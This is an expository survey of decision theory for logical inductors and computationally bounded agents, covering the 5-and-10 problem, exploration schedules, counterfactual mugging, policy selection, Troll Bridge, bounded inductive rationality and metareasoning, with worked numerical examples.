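Dorst and colleagues developed their account for modest experts, who are not certain what their own probabilities are. It therefore also suits logical inductors, which are uncertain of their own prices. The reflection principle cannot hold exactly for modest experts, but Value can. However, Dorst and colleagues' equivalence theorem does not transfer directly to logical inductors, because it assumes finitely many worlds and coherent probabilities.

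No published theorem seems to establish the value of waiting for logical inductors. The nearest statement is Garrabrant and colleagues' illustration of the conditional theorem, which treats an uncertain quantity as the value of a bundle of goods and services. Given that the market's later expectation of this value exceeds 70 cents, its current expectation would equal its current estimate of that later expectation, and so would also exceed 70 cents. This illustrates trust in the later valuation of one bundle. The value of waiting also involves a choice among several bundles, so the derivation applies the theorem to each action separately, with the agent's later share of the stake as the weight.

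## Untaken actions and choices that others predict

The case for waiting assumed that each action's payoff doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. In the digit bet, the deductive process can settle what the bet would have paid even if the agent took the sure payment, because the digit is the same either way. In many other decisions, an agent may learn what an action pays only by taking it, or other people may pay the agent according to what they predict it will do. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, presents these as separate obstacles and thinks that both would also arise for theories that don't use logical inductors.

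### Five dollars or ten

Every day an agent takes either 5 dollars or 10 dollars. Write Aₙ for the amount it takes on day n, and let its utility be Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so 5 dollars is worth 0.5 and 10 dollars is worth 1. The agent takes the 5 if

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10),

and takes the 10 otherwise. The two sides are the market's expectations of the agent's utility, conditional on each choice. One would expect the agent to settle on the 10, but Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors it settles on the 5.

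He constructs such an inductor by changing the standard algorithm so that one trader starts with most of the money. This trader makes conditional bets, which are canceled if the condition turns out false. It uses its money to hold the prices of two bets in place.

| Bet | Price | Buyer's gain if the agent takes 5 | Buyer's gain if the agent takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays the day's utility, cancelled unless the agent takes 5 | 0.50 | 0 | cancelled |
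| pays the day's utility, cancelled unless the agent takes 10 | 0 | cancelled | 1 |

At these prices the agent takes the 5. The bet on the 5 then pays exactly what it cost, and the bet on the 10 is cancelled. The rich trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may see that the bet on the 10 is far too cheap and buy it every day, but they never collect, because its low price keeps the agent from taking the 10. They also can't raise the price, since they have much less money. No trader makes unlimited gains, so the market is a valid logical inductor. The argument assumes that each day's choice and payoff become known before the next day. If they take longer, the rich trader can use the same strategy on a sparser set of days.

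Provability induction doesn't prevent bad estimates for actions the agent doesn't take. After some day, the agent never takes the 10, so the price of "the agent takes the 10 on day n" tends to 0. The price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets utility 1" also tends to 0. The conditional price is the second price divided by the first, and this ratio can take any value as both shrink. If the prices are 0.001 and 0.00001, for example, the market gives the agent a 1 percent chance of getting utility 1 if it takes the 10.

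Agents that choose by searching for proofs have the same problem. If an agent doesn't take the 10, then "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true, because a conditional with a false first half is always true in Boolean logic. The agent may turn down the 10 because it found a proof of that sentence. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that exact logic would solve the problem in this example. Suppose the prices on each day obeyed Boolean logic exactly and every proved sentence had a price of one dollar. It is easy to prove that the 10 is worth 1, so the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than 1" would be exactly 0. The conditional expectation would then be exactly 1, however unlikely the agent was to take the 10. But Eisenstat regards the example as only an illustration. Logical induction is meant for decisions in which the agent can't prove what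 its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductors fail, and his rich trader is contrived. Another commenter asked how representative the example is. Eisenstat answered that nobody can analyse the dynamics of a logical inductor very precisely, so researchers consider the worst case. He expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real ones, but he calls the question difficult. The same commenter suggested adding traders who bet, before each decision, that every action has at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

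### Taking every action now and then

The usual remedy is therefore ε-exploration, which makes the agent try every action occasionally. Before comparing the two expectations, the agent checks the price of "I take the 5" and takes the 5 if that price is below a small number ε, then does the same for the 10. An agent that would otherwise always take the 5 now takes the 10 exactly when the price of "I take the 10" is below ε. That makes "I take the 10" an instance of the self-referential sentence χ with threshold ε, so its price settles near ε and the agent takes the 10 on about that fraction of days, in a pattern that no fast trader can predict.

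If ε is 1 percent, anyone who sells the bet on the 10 for nothing loses a dollar per bet on about one day in a hundred. The rich trader eventually runs out of money, however much it started with. The conditional expectation of the 10 then rises to 1, and the agent takes the 10 on all but about 1 percent of days, so its average utility is about 0.995.

Taking a terrible action 1 percent of the time is too dangerous for an agent that makes many important decisions. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, describes an agent whose rate of exploration falls over time. The rate has to approach zero so that the agent loses almost nothing in the long run, but the total amount of exploration has to be infinite so that a trader who keeps betting that a good action would turn out badly runs out of money.

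| Chance of exploring on day n | Expected explorations in 1,000 days | Expected explorations over all days | Rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | unlimited | 1% |
| 1/2ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/n | 7.5 | unlimited | 0 |

Only the last row meets both conditions, and it still has a gap. A trader might interfere only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, perhaps because the most is at stake then. The chances of exploring on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 1, so a rich trader can survive. The post's solution is to give a weight to every set of days that a fast program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If a set has weight p, the agent explores with probability at least p/k on the kth day in that set. Exploration is then unlimited on every such set, and the overall rate still falls to zero.

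*A difficulty with density-zero exploration* argues that if the market learns only after a long delay whether the agent explored, a trader who bets on the rate of exploration may build up unlimited possible debts. If the trader restricts its bets to avoid this, it may never earn enough to enforce the rate. The author later marked the post as right but not very relevant. Quick feedback on some of the days in question is enough, because if the agent explores infinitely often on those days, it also explores infinitely often in the whole set.

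No schedule helps with irreversible actions, because the remedy requires taking every action infinitely often. The agent must never take an action that would permanently destroy everything of value.

### When exploring differs from choosing

Exploration gives the agent two ways to take the same action: because it looks best, or because the exploration rule applies. Garrabrant considers it a larger problem that these two ways can have different consequences, especially if somebody is predicting the agent. He changes the utility in the 5-and-10 problem to

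Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it now gets far more if the market predicts that it will take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large sum in a box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a smaller sum on the table. Here the predictor is the agent's own market. The payoffs below are for 1 percent exploration and leave out the division by 1,000.

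| Agent's habit | Price of "takes the 5" | Payoff for taking 5 | Payoff for taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| usually takes 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| usually takes 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 earns 104 on most days. On the days when it explores by taking the 10, it earns 109, because the market cannot predict which days those will be and its prediction is already fixed. The agent learns that taking the 10 pays 5 more, switches to it, and ends up with 11.

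The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent of this kind faces an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If they start out cooperating, the agent's occasional random defections surprise the opponent, so they give the agent a higher payoff than cooperating does. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect it.

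Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a similar limitation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that in Newcomb-like problems, agents using value-based methods, which estimate what each action is worth, can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it chooses is optimal given that the agent follows it. "Always take the 5" is not ratifiable, since an agent known to follow it would get 109 instead of 104 by taking the 10.

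### A separate set of prices for each action

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen replaces conditional prices with a separate table of prices for each possible action. Each day, the traders receive a possible action as input and submit the orders they would make if the agent took it. The market maker then computes the prices for that action. The agent calculates each action's expected utility from that action's table and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent therefore never has to divide by the price of an action it is unlikely to take.

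Benson-Tilsen's scheme can't reward traders for being right about actions the agent didn't take, because only the prices for the action the agent took go into the history by which the algorithm judges traders on later days. A trader that predicts the 10 will pay nothing therefore loses no money as long as the agent keeps taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a natural baseline. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces the agent's decision rule.

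### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even for an agent that knows exactly what each action would lead to. A very reliable predictor picks a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the digit is even, it pays the agent 10,000 dollars only if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. This is a version of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that usually involves a coin toss.

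Before anyone has computed the digit, its price for "odd" is 0.5.

| Policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Expected value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is the better policy, and it remains so as long as the price of "odd" is below 10,000/10,100, or about 99 cents. But by the time the predictor asks for the money, the agent has computed the digit and found it odd. The price of "odd" is then about a dollar, so the expected value is −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, and the agent refuses. The predictor foresees this and so pays nothing on even digits. Over 1,000 such digits, half of them odd, an agent that always pays when asked would gain 4.95 million dollars, while an agent that follows its latest prices gets nothing.

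Garrabrant analyzes a version of the problem in which the agent chooses between 5 and 10 and a random bit replaces the digit. The agent knows the bit, but a much more powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets up to 100 extra, in proportion to the predictor's confidence that the agent would take the 5 if the bit were 0. The best policy is to take the 10 when the bit is 1, earning 110, and the 5 when it is 0, for an average of 57.5. The agent instead learns to take the 10 almost always and earns about 10. This is because its choice when the bit is 1 doesn't affect what it would have done with a 0, and when the bit is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction.

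He argues that the situation is common, even though it looks contrived. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing harms them somewhat socially, so that their silence won't reveal when they do have one. Poker players bluff for much the same reason. He is also concerned about what he calls reflective stability. An agent that doesn't yet know the bit, but knows that it will take the 10 either way, would like to bind itself to take the 5 if the bit turns out to be 0. If it could, it would rewrite itself to use a different decision theory.

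### Why free waiting still pays

The agent in the mugging would rather decide now than compute the digit first, which seems to contradict the result that waiting, when it is free, is worth at least as much as acting at once. An agent that could make a binding commitment today to pay would value it at 4,950 dollars, while an agent that waits and then follows its prices gets 0. The value of deliberation is therefore −4,950 dollars, even though the later price is perfectly accurate.

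But the result about waiting assumes fixed payoffs. In the mugging, whether the agent gets the 10,000 dollars depends on how it would act on its later belief, so changing its rule changes the payoffs. If we hold the rule fixed, the result applies again. Suppose the agent will certainly refuse once it knows that the digit is odd. The predictor then pays nothing on even digits, so the agent only has to decide whether to give away 100 dollars on odd ones, and waiting to learn the digit does no harm.

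An agent bound by its promise can compute the digit without harm, because the result doesn't affect whether it pays. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post by the researcher Martín Soto. He argues that an agent that reacts to news as its past self would have wanted never needs to stay ignorant, because no information can make it act against its past self's wishes.

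### Going back to a prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, builds this idea into the decision rule. The agent follows the policy that looked best according to its prior, the beliefs it had before making any observations, rather than choosing the action that looks best now. An updateless agent therefore pays in a counterfactual mugging with an ordinary coin. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, considered this kind of policy selection one of two promising directions for decision theory. The other was logical counterfactuals, an account of what would follow if a program produced an output that it does not produce.

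A logical inductor has no suitable prior to go back to, because its first prices can be arbitrary. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* examines one way around this problem. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits without any information that a bit stands for a sentence of arithmetic. The hope is that, without this information, it is still uncertain about a digit of pi.

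A powerful universal inductor favours strings that a short program can produce. A short program can write out all the digits of pi, but a string that matches pi for a billion places and then departs from it takes a longer program. After seeing enough digits, the inductor is therefore confident of the next ones, even without being given the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Counterfactual mugging requires uncertainty about what a calculation will output, whereas this inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in.

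*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* replaces UDT's prior with a long list of similar problems. The agent calculates how each strategy would have done on average so far and follows the best. When the problems are muggings over consecutive digits of pi, paying averages nearly 4,950 dollars, so the agent pays even when it knows that today's digit is odd. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the list. If it contained only the odd digits, the agent would face the same request each time, but paying would lose 100 dollars on average, so the agent would refuse. The post gives only a rule of thumb for choosing, that the broader of two lists is usually better.

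### Early prices choose, later prices inform

Abram Demski proposed a compromise in *policy selection solves most problems*. To act on day n, the agent first looks at the prices of a much earlier day m, for instance m = log₂ n. With these prices it picks a policy, which is a program that reads the prices of day n and outputs an action:

chosen policy = the p with the highest Eₘ(U | the agent's policy is p).

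On day m, the sentences about day n may be too long for anyone to trade in yet, so Demski has the agent estimate the average result over all the days for which day m is the choosing day. A little exploration among policies prevents the 5-and-10 failure.

Suppose the agent acts on day 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰, so it chooses its policy on day 20. If nobody can predict the digit by day 20, the price of "the digit is odd" is about 0.5 that day, and "pay when asked" is worth 4,950 dollars. On day 1,048,576 the agent knows that the digit is odd and pays anyway. In most other decisions, the chosen policy will be to take the best action by the latest prices, so the agent still benefits from the extra computing time.

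The method also helps with the Newcomb-like version of the 5-and-10 problem, if the predictor uses prices from some day between m and n. An agent that follows its latest prices can compute the prediction exactly, so it treats the prediction as settled and takes the 10. An agent that chooses a policy on day m does so before the prediction is made, and the predictor can work out the policy. A policy of taking the 5 then earns about 105 and a policy of taking the 10 earns about 10, so the agent chooses the 5.

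Demski calls this a dirty hack, and m is difficult to choose. If m is too late, the market's prices may already reflect the digit, and the agent will refuse to pay. If m is too early, the agent chooses its policy using prices from a market that has hardly begun to learn. A slowly growing m covers digits that are easier to compute, but it delays the day when the agent starts to behave sensibly. With m = log₂ n, the agent has to reach day 2¹⁰⁰⁰ before it chooses policies using the prices of day 1,000.

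Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that even earlier prices could be used to decide how to use the early ones. Soto, who had tried something similar with Demski, replied that extra layers only move the problem, because choices made using the earliest layer are still foolish. He thinks the problem has no general solution, since nobody can say which information to ignore without either thinking about it first or starting with a lucky prior. Demski now thinks it would be better to follow human intuitions about when to ignore information.

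### A bridge that policy selection does not cross

Demski also describes a problem called Troll Bridge, which no choice of m solves. An agent can stay for a payoff of 5 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is 0. A sensible agent should decide to cross and get 10. The argument that it won't relies on Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Here, S is "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

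1. Suppose there is a proof of S by day m. The market then expects crossing to pay 0, so the best policy is to stay.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
3. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. The agent can follow this argument too. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and the agent never crosses except when it explores.

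If m grows slowly, the market finds this proof later, but it still finds it. Demski credited the main ideas to Eisenstat and said he hadn't checked the sketch in detail. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the money were determined to cross. Demski answered that the trader would lose its money as soon as the theorem prover started to prove that crossing is bad, at least in versions of logical induction where the price of a sentence jumps to a dollar once it is proved. He agreed that somebody should check this more carefully.

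In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski became more critical of the approach. Updateless agents are supposed to avoid updating, but thinking longer is a kind of updating. An agent that thinks only briefly before it chooses a policy needs early beliefs that at least reflect how poor they are, and logical induction doesn't provide them. The problem is worse when two such agents interact, because each wants to commit first so that the other has to adapt. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

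### Whether the agent should pay

Some people think that refusing is no mistake at all. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* puts the difficulty sharply. To the program that has to decide, a request to pay because a digit is odd looks much like a request to pay because 2+2=4. One commenter argued that the mugging isn't even well defined. If the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even. A predictor can lie to the agent about the digit only if the agent doesn't check. (In the version above, the same difficulty arises when the digit is even and the predictor has to work out how the agent would respond to an odd one.)

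One commenter suggested that the predictor could compare the lengths of proofs. If "the digit is odd, therefore the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is odd, therefore the agent refuses", the predictor should conclude that the agent pays. Dai objected that this fails if the digit is very easy to compute, because both proofs are then short for reasons unrelated to the agent. Another commenter thought it mattered how the predictor picked the digit, because a predictor who knows the digits could ask only about odd ones and collect 100 dollars every time. If the predictor demonstrably chose at random, this commenter would keep paying even when the digit was as obvious as 2+2=4.

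The comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* include a middle position, that an agent should be updateless about observations but not about computations. Such an agent would pay in a mugging decided by a coin but refuse in one decided by a digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and the position's defender was willing to lose the occasional mugging for that benefit. Soto objected that there may be no sharp line between computations and observations, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they compute.

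Another commenter pointed out that refusing need not be inconsistent. An agent that uses what philosophers call sophisticated choice plans on the assumption that it will later do whatever seems best at the time. It foresees that it will refuse, so it never makes a plan it fails to carry out. Dai replied that before learning how the coin landed, such an agent would still rewrite itself into one that pays, if it could. Whether that counts against the agent depends on whether a rational agent must endorse its own way of deciding.

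Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest that whether an agent should ignore what it has learned depends on how the predictor reasons. In their example, the agent sees several tosses of a biased coin before the toss that decides the mugging. On heads it is asked to pay 10 dollars, and on tails it gains 100 dollars if it would have paid on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses it saw and pay. They would like an agent to treat its computations the same way, ignoring the results only when it expects to gain by doing so.

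They conclude that logical induction doesn't yet support a decision theory of this kind, partly because it has no clear counterpart to an observation. An unpublished modification by Eisenstat, Bayesian Logical Induction, adds conditions on sentences too large for the market to have priced, so that each day's change in prices can count as an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that more conditions of this type would be enough to support a version of UDT.

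## Decision rules proposed for reasoners with limited computation

An agent that follows a logical inductor's conditional prices can keep taking 5 dollars when 10 are on offer, because it never learns what reward it would have received for taking the 10. Oesterheld and colleagues respond with a theory of bounded inductive rationality that doesn't use prices for sentences. It judges an agent by its choices, its estimates of the rewards from those choices, and the rewards it actually gets. An older approach, metareasoning, keeps the probabilities and treats each computation as an action that uses up time or other resources.

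### Hypotheses that promise rewards

At each step t, the agent chooses one of a finite set of options, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The theory leaves the rewards of the other options undefined. A hypothesis likewise recommends an option and promises a reward at each step. The theory works for any set of hypotheses, such as all computer programs of 8 megabytes, but most of the theorems concern hypotheses that run within a given time limit.

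The criterion has two parts.

1. **No overestimation.** For every margin ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T steps stays below ε from some T onwards.
2. **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis at a step if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. For each hypothesis, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or there is a set M of test steps, at which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended, on which the hypothesis's record

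Σ (rₜ − promiseₜ), summed over the steps t in M up to T,

tends to minus infinity as T runs through the steps at which the agent rejects it.

An agent could meet the first condition by always estimating 0, or the second by always estimating 1. Together, the conditions require the agent to raise its estimates to the level that some hypothesis can reliably deliver, and then to earn that much.

Suppose that at each step t an agent chooses between a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1, and a sure payment of 0.6. The hypothesis "take the sure payment, promise 0.6" always earns exactly what it promises, so its record on any test set is 0. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so the agent's estimate is eventually always at least 0.6. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn at least 0.6 on average. If it cannot predict the digits, the bet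 pays only 0.5 on average, so it takes the sure payment on all but a vanishing share of steps. If the sure payment were 0.3, the hypotheses "take the bet, promise 0.49", "take the bet, promise 0.499" and so on would raise the estimate to 0.5, and the agent would learn to bet.

The agent compares each hypothesis with its own promises because following whichever hypothesis has earned the most in tests could favor a worse rule. Suppose the best option is worth 0.4 on some steps and 0.9 on others. If the agent happens to test "take the best option" on the low-value steps and a worse rule on the high-value ones, the worse rule may earn more. Promises remove this bias because a hypothesis can promise 0.4 on low-value steps and 0.9 on high-value ones.

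### An auction that meets the criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that runs an auction at every step. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and receives a small allowance at each step. It bids the reward it promises, or its whole account if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.

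Suppose hypothesis A promises a reward of 1 for an option whose reward is always 0.2, and hypothesis B promises 0.6 for an option whose reward is always 0.6. A has 2 in its account and B has 1. The table leaves out allowances.

| Step | A's bid | B's bid | Reward | A's account afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

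From step 3 on, A can win only when allowances have raised its account above 0.6. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of an allowance, the kth hypothesis gets 1/(nk²) at step n. If A is first on the list, it receives about 14.4 over the first million steps. Each further win reduces its account by more than 0.4, so the agent tests A at most about 40 times in that period.

The auction meets both conditions. The agent's estimates are the bids that winners pay, and no account falls below zero, so the estimates can exceed the rewards by at most the total of all allowances. That total grows more slowly than the number of steps. The auction also satisfies coverage because each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting must therefore have lost all its allowances in tests.

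The size of the allowances involves a trade-off. The second row of the table below shows another schedule that satisfies the proof's conditions. The last column assumes that some hypothesis already delivers 0.5 and that the tenth hypothesis on the list could deliver more.

| Allowance of the kth hypothesis at step n | Largest average overestimate after 1,000 steps | Steps before the tenth hypothesis can outbid 0.5 |
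|---|---|---|
| 1/(nk²) | 0.012 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n k²) | 0.10 | about 660 |

A generous schedule finds good hypotheses sooner than a less generous one but wastes more steps on bad ones. Both schedules satisfy the criterion, because it concerns only the limit.

The auction takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm. At any step it runs only finitely many hypotheses and picks the highest bid, so it needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses. It does need some extra time, provided that the agent keeps facing real choices and estimating rewards below 1. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, some hypothesis could compute its choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would always reject this hypothesis and never test it.

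### What such an agent learns

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option worth at least Lₜ, the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of the Lₜ. This solves the 5-and-10 problem without a schedule of random exploration. The agent receives the promised reward whenever it tests the hypothesis "take the 10, promise 1", so it cannot keep rejecting that hypothesis. They also prove that if an option's payoffs look random to any program with the agent's computing time, but have means that a fast program can compute, the agent learns to earn at least those means.

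The theorems also cover payoffs that depend on a prediction of the agent. In one example, one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that always picked the better option would contradict itself. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the certain 0.5.

Studies of repeated choice usually aim for low regret, the gap between the best option's reward and the agent's own. In the same example, regret is 0.5 whatever the agent does, unless it can randomise in a way the predictor does not foresee. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a case in which minimising regret lowers the agent's reward. Let p be the probability that the agent picks option 1. Option 1 gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always gives p/4 more. An agent that always picks option 2 has no regret and gets 0.25, while one that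 always picks option 1 has a regret of 0.25 and gets 0.75.

Their result on games is a folk theorem, meaning a theorem that many different outcomes can be stable. In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees a player at least 0.25. Two agents that meet the criterion can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 0.25 on average, including near-constant cooperation.

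The proof constructs such a pair. Both agents estimate 0.6 and cooperate on, for example, 90 percent of steps, which is enough to give them an average reward of at least 0.675. On the remaining steps, one agent tests an action while the other defects. The hypothesis "defect, promise 0.9" is tested only on those steps, receives 0.25 each time, and so loses its credibility. Cooperation survives because neither agent ever tests defection against a cooperator. The theorem therefore establishes that cooperation is possible, whereas regret minimisers, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, necessarily end up defecting. The theorem does not establish that cooperation is likely, and it allows patterns in which one player gets barely more than 0.25.

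*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way to reach cooperation, using agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. But the idealised version starts from a Solomonoff prior over all computable universes, so it is not a model of limited computation.

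### Compared with the logical induction criterion

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Output on each day | a price for every sentence | one choice and one estimate |
| Challengers | polynomial-time traders | any chosen set of hypotheses |
| What counts as failure | a trader gains without limit at bounded risk | the agent overestimates on average, or keeps rejecting a hypothesis whose tests do not discredit it |
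| Feedback | every theorem, in time | the reward of the option taken |
| Treatment of self-reference | orders vary continuously with prices | untaken options have no reward |
| Known algorithm | an infeasible search for prices | an auction |
| Missing part | a decision rule | coherent probabilities |

Both criteria concern only the long run. Both existence proofs give every challenger a little money and let the successful ones gain influence. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some stronger version of their criterion would also imply coherent beliefs. They also conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor that randomises its choices. No later paper seems to have settled either question.

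### Learning to buy computation

The theory doesn't explicitly include buying computation, but it allows any option, including "compute, then choose". Suppose the agent can pay 0.05 to have a slower outside computer calculate the digit, and then take the better of the bet and a sure payment x. This option pays 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x − 0.05 on average.

| Sure payment x | Take it | Bet at once | Compute, then choose |
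|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.925 |

A simple hypothesis can recommend the best entry in each row and promise slightly less than its value. The theorem on random-looking payoffs then implies that the agent eventually earns at least the average of the best entries. To do so, it must pay for the calculation when x lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and decline otherwise. The agent learns when to calculate by testing, the same way it learns everything else.

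This approach has several limits. The agent's own running time is fixed in advance, so it can get more computation only when that is one of its options. The criterion judges each choice by that step's reward alone, so the agent does not learn to give up reward now for a result that will help later. If a decision never recurs, the agent has nothing to learn from. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell an agent how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem.

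### The net value of a computation

A reasoner that uses metareasoning estimates the value of a computation before running it. In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Hay, Russell and colleagues trace the idea to James Matheson, who applied the theory of the value of information to calculations in 1968. I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general method between 1988 and 1991.

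Before each step, the agent can run one of the available computations or stop and act. The standard one-step estimate is

net value = (expected utility of the best action after the computation) − (expected utility of the best action now) − cost.

The first term averages over the computation's possible results. The estimate assumes that the agent acts immediately after the computation. The exact value also accounts for any further computation the agent might do. An optimal agent stops when no available computation has a positive exact value.

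In Hay and colleagues' main example, an agent chooses between a sure payment, here 0.6, and an option that pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success is unknown, and at the start every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent can run simulations that succeed with the same chance. After s successes in n simulations, its estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 3 successes in 5 simulations, for example, the estimate is 4/7, or about 0.571, so the sure payment looks better.

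| Next simulation | Probability | New estimate | Best choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| succeeds | 4/7 | 0.625 | uncertain option | 0.625 |
| fails | 3/7 | 0.500 | sure payment | 0.600 |
| Average | | | | 0.614 |

The expected gain from one more simulation is 0.014. If the simulation costs 0.02, its net value is −0.006, so the agent should take the sure payment. If it costs 0.01, its net value is 0.004, so the agent should run it.

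If each simulation costs 0.02, stopping is also right when the value of simulating further is calculated exactly. Hay and colleagues show that when the sure payment is λ, one more simulation after the first n can gain the agent at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). For λ = 0.6 this bound falls to 0.02 at n = 9, so a tenth simulation is never worthwhile. Working backwards from the ninth shows that the agent should stop after the fifth.

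Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations an optimal agent runs is at most the value of learning everything divided by the cost of one computation. In general, though, a particular run can exceed any limit. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure payment of 0.5 and an option that succeeds with a chance of either 1/3 or 2/3. If the cost of simulating the uncertain option is low enough, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Four times out of nine, a pair of simulations gives one success and one failure, which puts the agent back where it began. The agent goes past 20 simulations about 3 times in 10,000, and because there is no limit on how long this can continue, the total cost of the simulations can exceed what the decision is worth.

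### Two computations that matter only together

The one-step estimate fails when no single result can change the choice. For example, a reasoner might choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if two distant digits of pi are both even or both odd, and nothing otherwise. Calculating each digit costs 0.05.

| Calculated | Probability of winning the bet | Expected utility | Cost | Net gain |
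|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither digit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| one digit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| both digits | 0 or 1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The one-step estimate gives each calculation a negative net value, so an agent that relies on the estimate takes the sure payment and forgoes a gain of 0.1. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) notes that the procedure contradicts its own assumption that the agent will act after one observation, because it then lets the agent make another.

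The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it calls for more computation, the optimal policy does too. In their test with 25 options, lowering the penalty for each simulation soon stopped improving the rule's choices, because eventually no single simulation could change them. Their "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of computations as long as they all bear on the same action, did much better. It would also handle the two digits, since both bear on the same bet. The earlier proposal for theorem provers, in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, avoids the problem by valuing a fixed number of further steps together.

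Decision rules can work well even when they rely on flawed estimates. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the single-step assumption untenable in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that examined many more positions. In small-board Go, a program using Hay and colleagues' rules for choosing simulations and saving unused ones for later moves won up to 64 percent of games against the usual method.

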